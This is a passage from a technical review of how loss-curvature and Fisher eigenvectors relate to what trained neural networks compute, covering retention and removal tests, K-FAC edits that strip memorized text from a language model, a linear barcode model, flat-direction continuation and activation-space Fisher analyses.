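For a ten-class network of this size, the bulk in Song and colleagues' sense would have 4,800 dimensions. It would include most of the flat directions and many that are sensitive, but not enough to rank in the top ten. The two studies agree if most learning takes place along these moderately sensitive directions. Belrose and Scherlis found that about 1,800 dimensions outside their bulk were enough for normal training, and that about 300 could be enough if they came from the directions along which training shrinks perturbations. Examining only the ten outliers would miss nearly all of these dimensions.

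### Predicting the effect of training data

Another line of work asks which training examples are responsible for a network's output. Influence functions estimate how the output on one input would change if training had left out a given example. The estimate multiplies the gradient q of the output by the gradient t of the training example's loss, with an inverse curvature matrix in between. In terms of the eigenvectors, it is

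Σ qᵢtᵢ / (λᵢ + ρ)

where qᵢ and tᵢ are the components of the two gradients along eigenvector i, and ρ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested which eigenvectors are needed to estimate how training data affect a network's outputs. They took the eigenvectors from a refinement of K-FAC, so the results apply at least approximately to the Fisher. They kept only eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they lowered tenfold at a time from 0.1 to 0.00001. To score the estimates, they retrained networks on 100 random halves of the training data and compared the predicted ranking of the outputs with the actual ranking. On two image datasets, using only high-eigenvalue directions made the predictions clearly worse.

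This is evidence that the top directions alone don't explain how training shaped the network's outputs, but the formula makes such a result likely. The average squared gradient along an eigenvector of the Fisher is its eigenvalue, so a typical term in the sum has a size of about λᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ). With ρ = 0.0001, as in this experiment, that is 1.00 for an eigenvalue of 10 and 0.99 for an eigenvalue of 0.01. All directions with eigenvalues well above ρ therefore count about equally, and there are far more small eigenvalues than large ones. Flat directions matter here because retraining can move the weights a long way along them, but the effect of retraining is a separate question from what the present weights do.

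### From learning to the finished network

The training experiments have the same limitation. They show which movements lower the loss from a certain point onwards, but contribution depends on c, how far the finished weights extend along a direction. Suppose we shift the whole valley, including the starting point, by five units along x, so that the floor is at x = 5. The gradient still points mostly along x, dominant-only updates still stall, and bulk-only updates still work, so an experiment that only compares training curves can't distinguish the two valleys. But setting x to zero at the end of training raises the loss by 12,500 in the shifted valley and not at all in the original.

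There is some evidence that real networks resemble the shifted valley. When Zakarin and Singh switched to dominant-only updates after just 30 steps, the loss kept falling until about step 50. A network may learn the coarse differences between classes early, along the steepest directions, and then have little left to gain there, but still depend on that early learning when training ends. Bulk-only training doesn't rule this out, because the dominant subspace turns as the weights change, so a movement in the bulk at one step may lie partly in the dominant subspace later.

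Evidence from training is more damaging to the claim that single eigenvectors are mechanisms. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that individual eigenvectors sometimes rotate quickly within the stable dominant subspace. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca, 2026) tracked the leading Hessian eigenvector of a digit classifier with roughly 100,000 weights. Under SGD, the eigenvector gradually settled and stayed spread over many weights. Under Adam, it concentrated on the equivalent of about ten weights and kept changing until it was almost unrelated to the leading eigenvector from earlier in training. A mechanism inferred from this eigenvector would therefore depend on the optimizer and on when training stopped.

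## Tests that keep only the top directions

A retention test shows whether the top eigenvectors are enough to preserve a behaviour. For a single layer, it has five steps:

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and estimate the layer's Fisher.
2. Compute its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … and sort them by eigenvalue, largest first.
3. Write the layer's trained weights w as the sum Σ cᵢvᵢ, where cᵢ = vᵢᵀw, and keep only the first k terms.
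4. Put the shortened sum into the network in place of w, leave all other layers alone, and measure performance.
5. Repeat for other values of k.

Keeping no eigenvectors (k = 0) sets all the layer's weights to zero, and keeping all of them restores the original network. The results at intermediate values of k are more informative, especially if some abilities return at a smaller k than others.

An early version of the test used the loss Hessian of a whole network. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) restored a digit classifier's trained weights along the Hessian's eigenvectors, starting with the largest eigenvalues. The classifier had about 42,000 weights and regained its full accuracy with roughly 2,500 eigenvectors, or 6% of the directions, but accuracy didn't begin to improve until about the 2,000th. The trained weights have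 components close to zero along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so restoring those components adds almost nothing.

One layer of a photo classifier behaved similarly. Its weights had their largest components along the 500th to 2,000th of 8,192 eigenvectors, and keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest components preserved the classifier's accuracy. The top 6% of directions can therefore be enough even when the top 5% do nothing by themselves. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) likewise reports that components along both steep and fairly flat directions matter for a small classifier's test accuracy.

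### Editing a language model with K-FAC

The exact Fisher of a layer in a large language model is too big to store, so Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) approximated it with K-FAC in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. *CrispEdit* (2026), another method for editing language models, uses K-FAC for the same reason.

Merullo and colleagues wanted to separate memorized text from general ability. Earlier work might suggest looking for memorized text in the top directions. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy propose using the curvature of the loss around a training example to measure how strongly a network has memorized it. They measure curvature with respect to the input, but Merullo and colleagues expect curvature with respect to the weights to behave similarly.

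However, they predict the reverse for an average over many examples, because averaging dilutes directions that matter to only one example. They write that such directions "largely cancel in the average", which isn't quite right, since no example can contribute a negative amount to the Fisher.

The experiments mainly used a 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, whose training data are public. About 20 million tokens of text were run through the model, with labels drawn from its own predictions, as the definition of the Fisher requires. K-FAC then gave two sets of eigenvectors for each weight matrix W: output-gradient patterns uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and input-activation patterns vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ.

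At one layer's input, the top 10% of the activation patterns responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text than to memorized text, while the bottom half responded 23% more strongly to memorized text. These are differences of degree, since both kinds of text activate patterns at both ends of the spectrum.

The edit rewrites W as a table of coefficients, Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ, one for each pair of patterns. The estimated eigenvalue of a pair is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps pairs in descending order of eigenvalue until they add up to a chosen share of the total, and sets all other coefficients to zero. For example, if the gradient eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the activation eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1. A threshold of 60% keeps only the first pair, which holds 72% of the total. The threshold is a share of total sensitivity, so a small fraction of the pairs can reach it when the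 spectrum is steep.

Merullo and colleagues' edit keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, regardless of the size of the weights' coefficients along them. EigenDamage, the pruning method of Wang and colleagues, uses the same eigenvectors but ranks them by λc², where λ is the eigenvalue and c is the coefficient, so it could keep a direction with a small eigenvalue if the coefficient is large. Merullo and colleagues' edit deletes such a direction. This may be a poor way to compress a model, but it is a more direct test of whether directions with large eigenvalues are enough.

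### How much recitation the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if the model, given the first 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly. They used half of 1,000 such passages to choose the settings and the other half to test the result. They also tested the model on 512 historical quotations that they had not used to choose the settings, asking it for the last eight tokens of each.

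The best settings kept 60% of the total sensitivity in three of the model's 32 MLP blocks (23 to 25). The edit changed the two matrices in each block that read the block's input. These blocks were chosen because the edit worked well there, so the results don't describe a typical layer.

They compared the edit with two others. BalancedSubnet (BSN) trains a mask that switches off individual weights to raise the loss on a list of memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. The SVD edit keeps only the largest singular values of certain weight matrices and needs no data about the model's activations or gradients. The table shows the percentage of test items that the model still recited exactly. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text, so lower is better.

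| 7-billion-weight model | Training passages (%) | Quotations (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| BSN | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |

The K-FAC edit removed nearly all recitation of the training passages and most recitation of the quotations. Perplexity rose by the equivalent of 0.18 nats per token, which is noticeable but far from a collapse. Some memorized text was still recoverable. When Merullo and colleagues changed the prompt's position, the average length of an exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

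The SVD edit, which keeps the largest parts of the weight matrices, worked about as well as keeping the most sensitive parts. This makes it hard to credit the Fisher for the result. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two choices may coincide if the weights are largest along the most common activation patterns, but they didn't test this directly. The Fisher did help in a 1-billion-weight model, where 27.7% of the quotations survived the K-FAC edit, compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit.

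The difference was also clearer in a vision transformer with 86 million weights, which Merullo and colleagues trained to classify images after giving 10% of them random labels. The original network reproduced 81.6% of the random labels, and both edits reduced this to 3.5%. The network gave 10.5% of these images their true label before editing, 66.5% after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after the SVD edit. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with SVD. So the network already had a general way to recognise most of the mislabelled images, and the memorised labels were overriding it.

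### Arithmetic and factual recall

The same edit damaged some of the language model's abilities much more than others. Accuracy on logical reasoning was 95–106% of its original level. On factual questions it was 93–99% of the original when the prompt included a text with the answer, but only 74–86% when the model had to answer from memory. On mathematics it was 66–74% of the original. The table gives the percentage correct on individual tests.

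| Test | Original | K-FAC edit | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Computer science questions | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Trivia, with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Mathematical word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |

BSN serves as a control. It raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, but it did much less harm to arithmetic and to trivia answered from memory. The K-FAC edit's losses on those tasks are therefore not just the result of general damage to the model. The exception is counting, which both edits hurt badly.

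In one word problem about the number of sheep in three cities, the original and edited models wrote the same reasoning word for word, ending with the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model added these numbers correctly to get 260, but the edited model got 220.

Among factual questions, accuracy fell least for common kinds of fact. It barely changed on questions about a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on questions about a company's chief executive.

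Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorized individual sums, or it may calculate with precise structures that it uses for few other inputs. They say these explanations are speculative and that low-ranked directions could hold sophisticated structure. In its summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire, the interpretability company where they work, compares the first possibility to people doing mental arithmetic with memorized multiplication tables.

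Either way, the network does arithmetic partly with directions that have low eigenvalues. A plausible reason is that answers to sums make up a tiny share of the tokens in ordinary text. If so, a Fisher computed on arithmetic problems should rank the same directions much higher. The results on facts fit this explanation, since performance fell most on the rarer kinds.

The survival of logical reasoning is limited evidence for the top directions, because the edit changed only three of the 32 MLP blocks and none of the attention layers. The top directions may carry those three blocks' share of the reasoning, or reasoning may hardly need the three blocks at all. The losses are easier to interpret. Deleting low-ranked directions in the three blocks was enough to reduce the model's accuracy on word problems by a third, even though the rest of the model was intact.

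### The exact Fisher of an image classifier

Bernstein and colleagues avoided K-FAC by using ResNet-20, a convolutional network small enough for an exact calculation. It has about 272,000 weights, and the largest layers of a standard version have 36,864 each. The exact Fisher of one such layer has 1.4 billion entries, which fit in the memory of one graphics processor. They also summed over all ten possible labels instead of sampling one, so the labels added no random error.

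They trained the network to 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photos in ten classes, modified to include examples that the network could only memorize. In one experiment, they added 500 noise images, each with the average brightness and variance of a random class and an independently chosen label. In the other, they changed the labels of 10% of the photos to a wrong class.

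After each projection, they re-estimated the statistics the network uses to rescale each channel. This restores the overall size of each channel's output, which makes the test easier to pass because the retained weights can have the wrong length as long as their pattern is right.

In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough to bring accuracy close to its maximum on both training photos and new ones. A standard first layer has 432 weights, so this is about a tenth of the directions. With the same 45 directions, the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their memorized labels. Guessing would get 10% right, so some memorization remained after the projection.

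In the last layer, accuracy on training photos, new photos and noise images rose together as k grew, and about 5% of the directions held nearly all the predictive information. A standard last layer has 640 weights, so 5% is about 32 directions. Bernstein and colleagues infer that by the last layer the network represents photos and noise images in the same way. If a noise image with the label "cat" produces the same activations as a photo of a cat, the last layer can't treat the two differently.

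A few top directions thus come closer to holding everything in the last layer than in any other layer. This reveals little about how the network works, because the earlier layers have already separated cats from dogs and the last layer only has to map a few activation patterns to ten classes.

### Which images a direction depends on

To find out which images produce which eigenvectors, Bernstein and colleagues computed participation ratios. Let qᵢ = vᵀFᵢv be the sensitivity of the predictions on image i to a step along v, where Fᵢ is the Fisher of that image alone. With n images, the participation ratio of v is

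Ψ = (Σ qᵢ)² / (n Σ qᵢ²)

If 50 of 1,000 images are equally sensitive to v and the rest are not sensitive at all, Ψ is 0.05. If all 1,000 are equally sensitive, Ψ is 1.

In the first layer of the network with noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Photos dominated the top eigenvectors, and noise images dominated the bottom ones. The averaging argument predicts this, but there may be a simpler explanation. If the pixels of a noise image are independent, the image is full of fine detail that photos lack. The first layer's low-ranked directions might respond to fine detail in general. Deleting them would then disrupt how the layer processes noise images without removing anything the network had memorized about them.

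The experiment with wrong labels avoids this problem because the mislabelled images are ordinary photos, but its evidence for separation was weaker. Keeping only the first layer's top directions made the network less likely to give these photos their wrong labels and raised accuracy on their true labels well above chance, but it didn't fully remove the memorized labels. Correctly and incorrectly labelled photos contributed in the same proportion to every part of the spectrum, so the partial separation in this layer can't be due to the two kinds of photo occupying different parts of it. Participation ratios measure sensitivity, while the outcome of a retention test also depends on how far the weights extend along each direction.

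### The choice of data for the Fisher

The separation also depended on which photos Bernstein and colleagues used to compute the Fisher, especially in the last convolutional layers. For the third layer from the end, they computed it using only correctly labelled photos. As k grew, accuracy on new photos peaked before the wrong labels had fully returned, and the network gave many mislabelled photos their true class. When they also used the mislabelled photos, the separation was much weaker.

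They found the same contrast when they ranked the directions of all layers together, ignoring the entries of the Fisher matrix that link different layers. With correctly labelled photos only, the top directions favoured the true classes, but with the full training data they mixed the true classes and the memorized labels.

The network's confidence may be part of the reason. If a two-class network gave 99% probability to its answer on a correctly labelled photo but only 90% on a mislabelled one, the factor p(1 − p) would be about nine times as large for the mislabelled photo. Other things being equal, the 10% of photos with wrong labels would then supply about half the total sensitivity, so averaging would no longer dilute them.

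The cleaner result is of limited use because leaving out the mislabelled photos requires knowing which ones they are. Part of the separation also follows from the definition, since any direction that affects the network's outputs only on those photos has an eigenvalue of zero in a Fisher matrix computed without them. In a retention test, "the top Fisher directions" therefore has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies the data used to compute the matrix.

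### Memorized tasks in a small transformer

Bernstein and colleagues also studied a transformer that memorizes tasks instead of individual examples. Each input is a sequence of pairs (x, y), where x is a list of five numbers and y = wᵀx for some hidden list w. The model has to work out w from the earlier pairs and predict the last y. This is called in-context learning because the model adapts to a new task without changing its weights. When the training data contain only a small fixed set of tasks, the model first improves on new tasks, then gets worse at them as it memorizes the training tasks.

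The transformer had three blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Keeping only the top Fisher directions in the second block's MLP made predictions worse for the memorized tasks but better for new ones. Performance on new tasks had fallen since its best point in training, and this change reversed about half of the drop. As with the mislabelled images, the model still had the general ability, but low-ranked directions had been interfering with it.

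But this MLP was the only layer of the transformer where the test gave this result. In the second block's attention layer, every projection lowered performance on both kinds of task, and restricting any of the remaining layers to its top directions did too. The low-ranked directions in those layers also contribute to the general ability, so we can't assume they hold only memorized material.

### The barcode model

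Bernstein and colleagues devised a linear model to see exactly when the test should work. Each example has r informative features and d "barcode" features. Informative feature i equals μᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The correct label has r components, and component i equals aᵢuᵢ. The barcode features are d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. They distinguish one example from another but carry no information about the correct label. In the training labels, the sign of component i is flipped with probability ρᵢ.

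A least-squares fit to n training examples gives some weight to the barcodes, because in a finite sample they happen to correlate with the flips. This is how the model memorizes wrong labels. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled examples by

ΔR = T · d / (n − r − d − 1), where T = Σ 4aᵢ²ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)

The formula holds when n − r is greater than d + 1. T is the total variance of the label noise, and the fraction measures how much of this noise the barcodes add to the predictions.

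With 1,000 training examples, 10 informative features, 400 barcode features, aᵢ = 1 and a flip probability of 0.1, T is 3.6 and the fraction is 400/589. Deleting the barcode weights then reduces the error by 2.44, or roughly five-sixths, leaving about 0.46. With 10,000 examples the reduction would be only 0.15, because accidental correlations weaken as the amount of data grows. With 1,000 examples and 900 barcode features it would be 36.4, because the model would have almost enough weights to fit every wrong label.

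This calculation deletes features already known to be barcodes, whereas a retention test chooses which directions to delete by their eigenvalues. The Fisher matrix of a linear model depends only on the inputs. In a very large sample, its eigenvalues are, up to a constant, μᵢ² for the informative features and 1 for the barcodes. Keeping the top directions therefore removes the barcodes first only if the informative features vary more than the barcodes (μᵢ² > 1).

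In a finite sample the requirement is stricter. An informative feature stands out from the barcodes only if

μᵢ² > 1 + √(d / (n − r))

which is 1.64 in the first example above. A feature with a variance of 1.5 would blend with the barcodes, and deleting low-ranked directions would delete part of it too. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the flip rate. When flips are rare, keeping everything gives the lowest error. When they are common, an intermediate k is best, because it removes more noise than useful information.

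If the informative features had a variance of 0.5, the top directions would hold the barcodes instead, and a retention test would preserve the memorized noise and delete the general rule. The definition of the Fisher allows this. The test separates general from memorized content in this model only because of an assumption about the data. The mixed results across the layers of real networks suggest that the corresponding assumption holds in some layers but not others.

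### What a successful retention test establishes

When a layer passes the test with k directions, its weights inside the top-k subspace are enough for the measured behaviour, as long as the other layers stay intact. This is evidence that the subspace as a whole contributes to the behaviour. It can't show that individual eigenvectors are mechanisms, because any other perpendicular directions that span the same subspace would give the same projected weights.

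The ranking also gives the top directions an advantage on common inputs. By the formula KL ≈ ½ Σ λᵢcᵢ², deleting directions with small eigenvalues should change predictions little on average if the weights don't extend far along them. Accuracy on a large test set is also an average, so a method that ranks directions by average effect should score well. The failures on particular kinds of input, such as sums and rare facts, are more informative than a high overall score.

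However, the formula can't fully explain the successes, because the deletions are usually too large for it to apply. Bernstein and colleagues find it surprising that a local measure such as the Fisher can identify the right subspace for such a large change to the weights. They suggest that a large change to the weights may sometimes change the network's function only slightly, as the work on sloppy models would predict, but they leave this for future research.

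### Memorized content is also computation

The network also computes with the directions outside the top ones, including when it recites memorised text. It has no separate store from which to copy a passage. To recite one, it has to recognise the opening, distinguish it from similar openings and give the highest probability to the correct token 48 times in a row, using the same matrix multiplications that it uses for everything else. The barcode model is a simpler example. Once fitted, it multiplies the barcode features by their weights and adds the result to every prediction, even though those weights encode only chance patterns in the training data.

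Many more inputs depend on a grammatical rule than on a memorized passage, with arithmetic and factual recall in between. The edit that removed memorized passages also removed some of the directions the model uses to add correctly, even when it is solving a new word problem rather than reciting one it has memorized.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in a controlled setting that memorized sequences resembling natural text become entangled with a model's general language abilities, which makes them hard to remove after training. Merullo and colleagues give an example of partial removal. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, their edited 7-billion-weight model still continued with "Privet Drive" but placed the street in London.

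## Tests that remove the top directions

A retention test can show that the top eigenvectors are enough for a behaviour, but not that the behaviour needs them, because other parts of the network might support it equally well. A removal test deletes them and keeps everything else, so a layer's weight vector w becomes

w′ = w − Σ cᵢvᵢ

where the sum runs over the top k eigenvectors. This usually changes the weights much less than a retention test does, so the formula ½ Σ λᵢcᵢ² has a better chance of predicting the cost.

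### Deleting the directions of one image

Bernstein and colleagues ran a removal test on weights using the Fisher of a single image instead of an average over a dataset. They reused the two kinds of ResNet-20 classifier from their retention tests, one that had memorized noise images and one that had memorized wrong labels. For a chosen image, they deleted the weights' components along the top k eigenvectors of that image's Fisher and re-estimated the statistics the network uses to rescale its channels. With ten classes, one image's Fisher has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so k = 9 deletes the weights' components along every direction to which the prediction on that image is sensitive.

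Removing an image's nine eigenvectors from the weights can erase the network's prediction for that image. Take one layer of a ReLU network that has no biases and no shortcuts around the layer. As long as no unit switches on or off, the logits are a linear function of the layer's weights, z = Jw. Any weight vector perpendicular to all nine eigenvectors, such as w′, produces ten equal logits, so the network would give every class a probability of 10%. ResNet-20 has biases, shortcuts and rescaling, so it may keep some of its original prediction, but the prediction should still degrade more for the targeted image than for most others.

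After the top k directions were removed, one network lost the labels of noise images more often than those of ordinary photos, and the gap widened as k grew. In the other network, mislabelled photos were less likely than correctly labelled ones to keep their assigned class. That network then gave the mislabelled photos their true class more often than the wrong one it had memorized, although this recovery didn't rise steadily with k.

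The effect on all the other images was usually tiny. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for the network trained with noise images.

| Images tested | Nothing deleted | Nine directions of a photo deleted | Nine directions of a noise image deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photos | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| New photos | 84.3 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| Noise images | 100.0 | 99.9 | 75.6 |

The last entry is the exception, because deleting the nine directions of one noise image made the network mislabel about a quarter of all the noise images. Accuracy fell with each deletion, to 98.4% after one direction, 96.1% after two and 90.5% after four.

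This result counts against the idea that each memorized example has its own directions. If it did, deleting one example's directions would not affect the others. Deleting one mislabelled photo's nine directions did have little effect on the others, and the network still gave 99.8% of the mislabelled photos their assigned labels. Unlike photos, noise images are all much alike to a network, because each is a field of random pixels. Deleting a noise image's directions may have disrupted how the network processes random pixels in general, without affecting anything specific to the labels.

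The results also show a faint trace of the class structure described earlier. Deleting one photo's nine directions left accuracy at 98.7% on training photos of the same class, compared with 99.8% on training photos overall, so errors were about six times as frequent within the class. When the deleted directions came from a noise image, accuracy on photos of its assigned class stayed at 99.9%.

The first column of the table is a control, because Bernstein and colleagues re-estimated the rescaling statistics there too. It shows that re-estimating them doesn't cause the damage by itself. Re-estimating them may repair some of the damage that a deletion causes. The table has no row for nine random directions, so we can't tell how much of the small fall in accuracy on new photos is specific to the Fisher.

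### No test of the dataset's top directions

No one appears to have published an experiment that deletes the top eigenvectors of the dataset-wide Fisher, or of the loss Hessian, from a network's trained weights and counts how many predictions change, although this is the obvious test of whether the network needs them. Merullo and colleagues deleted the low-ranked directions, and Song and colleagues removed the top directions from training updates but not from the existing weights.

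Retention tests suggest that the effect of removing the top directions would vary from layer to layer. In the digit classifier described earlier, the trained weights had almost no component along the steepest eigenvectors, so removing it would barely change the weights. In the last layer of ResNet-20, about 5% of the directions held nearly all the predictive information. Removing those should severely damage the network's predictions, unless the other 95% duplicate that information.

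Some engineers already avoid changing weights along the top directions because they consider it too risky. *CurvDelta* (2026) is a method for teaching a model something new, or making it forget something, without changing its other behaviour. It computes the two K-FAC factors of a layer on data where the behaviour should stay the same, then projects the leading eigenvectors of both factors out of any proposed weight change ΔW. By the quadratic formula, the remaining change has an effect of at most ½κ‖ΔW‖² on that data, where ‖ΔW‖ is the length of ΔW and κ is the largest eigenvalue among the remaining directions. But the method leaves the trained weights' components along the top directions in place, so its success would show that changing those components is risky without showing that the model needs them.

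The closest experiment with dataset-wide eigenvectors is in *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, a write-up of a project in the SERI MATS research programme. The researchers overlaid images of handwritten digits on coarse 6 × 6 patterns, always pairing a digit and a pattern with the same label, so a small image classifier could learn to read either one. A network trained only on the overlaid images reached about 95% accuracy on them and more than 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone, so it had learned both. The main experiments used a network given extra training on the separate images, which produced a cleaner signal.

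They then tried to break one ability and spare the other by changing the weights by

Δθ = t (I − VVᵀ) v

Here v is, for example, a top eigenvector of the loss Hessian on the digits, the columns of V are the top eigenvectors on the patterns, and t sets the distance. The factor in brackets removes from v the directions to which the loss on the patterns is most sensitive. As t grew, the loss rose on the targeted images and stayed low on the others, and accuracy showed the same split.

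For small steps, this selectivity follows from how v was constructed. The experiment also showed that the two sets of steep directions overlapped little enough that the projection did not remove everything, and that the selectivity lasted until one ability had broken down. This is some evidence that the two abilities depend on different weights. However, pushing the weights along v measures how sensitive each ability is to that change, not how much the weights contribute to the ability.

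The method also needs a separate dataset for each ability. According to the paper, one can't simply sort the Hessian eigenvalues for the combined images into those that belong to digits and those that belong to patterns. This is evidence against the idea that a single list of top eigenvectors would keep the mechanisms separate.

### Moving along the flat directions instead

The converse test is to change the weights in directions that the output ignores and see whether the computation changes. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, did this on a large scale. They measured how far the outputs had drifted from the original ones with a loss L, which is half the behavioural loss described earlier. At the original weights, its flat directions are the ones with the smallest Fisher eigenvalues. Huang and colleagues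 counted a direction as flat if its eigenvalue was below a small fraction of the largest one, between a thousandth and a ten-millionth depending on the experiment. The procedure then repeats three steps:

1. Move the weights a short way along a flat direction.
2. Take a few steps of gradient descent on L to restore the original outputs.
3. If the outputs still differ too much, recompute the flat directions at the new weights.

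The abx model shows why the second step is necessary. At a = b = 1, the flat direction is (1, −1)/√2. Moving to a = 1.1 and b = 0.9 changes the product ab to 0.99, so the output changes by 1% even though the eigenvalue along that direction is exactly zero. Gradient descent on L then brings the weights to about (1.105, 0.905), where the product is 1 again but the hidden activation ax is 10.5% larger than at a = 1. Repeating the steps can move the weights any distance along the curve ab = 1.

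A larger hidden activation is hardly a new mechanism, but the networks that Huang and colleagues studied changed far more. One was a recurrent network, which updates the same 64 hidden units at every time step. It had to store three bits, each set by the most recent nonzero signal on its own input channel. After ordinary training, the hidden units had one stable state for each of the eight possible combinations of bits, and these eight states formed the corners of a cube.

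After a random walk along flat directions, the eight resting points disappeared. The hidden activity kept changing while the network held a memory, mostly in directions that the output layer ignores. It stayed within one of eight separate regions, and the output depended only on which region. The new network still performed the task with over 99.9% accuracy. When Huang and colleagues chose the flat steps to change the hidden activity as much as possible, the networks ended up further from the original than independently trained networks.

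They also applied the method to vision transformers trained on a large collection of photos and found representations that differed more from the original network's than those of separately trained models with other architectures did.

These results make it hard to equate a network's mechanism with its steep directions. The two recurrent networks give the same answers, but an explanation in terms of resting points would be correct only for the first. A long series of steps, each of which barely changed the output, produced the difference between them.

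Two details limit the conclusion. First, the restoring steps may move the weights along steep directions, and the flat directions are recomputed along the way, so the total change in the weights isn't simply a combination of the original network's flat directions. Second, the outputs agreed only on the kind of input used to define L. Among the networks moved furthest, one lost its memories more easily when Huang and colleagues disturbed the hidden units, and another drifted when it had to remember for longer than usual. If the Fisher had been computed on long memory periods, some of those directions would presumably not have been flat.

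### The Fisher of hidden activations

Researchers have done more removal experiments on activations than on weights. For a given input, let h be the vector of activations at some layer, and let J_h hold the derivatives of the logits with respect to h. The activation Fisher is

G = J_hᵀ (diag p − ppᵀ) J_h

and changing the activations by Δh changes the prediction by about ½ ΔhᵀGΔh nats. This is the same construction as before with h in place of the weights. Its average over inputs is also familiar, because it is the factor E[ggᵀ] in K-FAC. Since h typically has a few thousand entries, G has only millions and fits easily in memory.

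Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, changed the activations of several language models by random steps of equal length, either within the span of the top eigenvectors or perpendicular to it. At almost every layer, steps within the span changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more than perpendicular steps did, and the gap usually widened towards the output. The number of sensitive directions, estimated from the spread of the eigenvalues, grew with depth but stayed far below the number of dimensions.

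The paper concludes that most of the information relevant to predictions lies in a small set of directions. The experiment shows only that disturbing the activations along those directions greatly harms predictions. Adding a random step doesn't reveal what information the activations held there beforehand.

A second result from the same work supports the warning about "loss curvature". For small steps, the Fisher alone poorly predicted changes in the loss on the true next token, because the gradient of the loss mattered more. The Fisher predicted the KL divergence from the model's original prediction well, once the steps were large enough to produce a measurable change.

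Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested actual deletions. The model was Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features, supplied the things to delete. Each feature has a direction d in activation space and, on a given input, a strength s. Setting it to zero changes the activations by Δh = −s·d, so the predicted cost is

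½ s² dᵀGd

which has the same form as the ½λc² for weights. Picozzi carried out 303 such deletions, involving 57 features, and compared the prediction with the exact KL divergence each time. The rank correlation was 0.997.

This result is impressive, but it tests the formula rather than the eigenvectors. The formula predicts the effect of deleting a feature from the whole of G and the strength s, and a feature may lie across many eigenvectors. Activation magnitude, which ignores G, already gave a rank correlation of 0.896. Deleting a feature along the steepest direction would have little effect if the feature were barely active. Rank correlation also checks only the order of the effects, so it would be perfect even if every prediction were twice the true value.

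The formula probably works better here than it does for weights because the changes are smaller. One feature is a small part of the activations, whereas pruning can delete most of a layer. In a separate experiment, Picozzi used G to choose how to alter the activations of 11 models and found that predictions were, as usual, less accurate for larger changes. The measured advantage over ordinary steps was 0.92 of the predicted advantage for the smallest changes and 0.76 for the largest.

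Picozzi also points out that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to h and undo it in the next layer without changing any predictions. As with weights, this change of coordinates generally alters the eigenvectors, but not how much deleting a given feature worsens the predictions.

The distinction also matters when compressing a model. In *Beyond Variance*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) compressed the activations of Mistral-7B to half their dimensions. They chose which directions to keep by multiplying activations by gradients, which is closer to measuring contribution than sensitivity. The compressed model answered 50.4% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 42.8% when they kept the directions in which activations vary most and 54.1% before compression.

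### Removing the steep part of a steering vector

Researchers can also remove the top directions from a steering vector, which is a fixed vector they add to a layer's activations to change a model's behaviour, for example to make its answers more cheerful. The standard way to make one is to run the model on pairs of contrasting examples and average the differences in activations. The resulting vector often works poorly, and on some inputs it has the opposite of the intended effect.

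Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the reason in the curvature. They chose a word that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for a positive answer, and measured the loss for generating that word first. They studied the Hessian of this loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the steering vector. Its main part is the activation Fisher at the steered activations, averaged over inputs and multiplied by the square of the steering strength. They estimated the top 15 eigenvectors of the Hessian from only 12 prompts and removed the steering vector's components along them.

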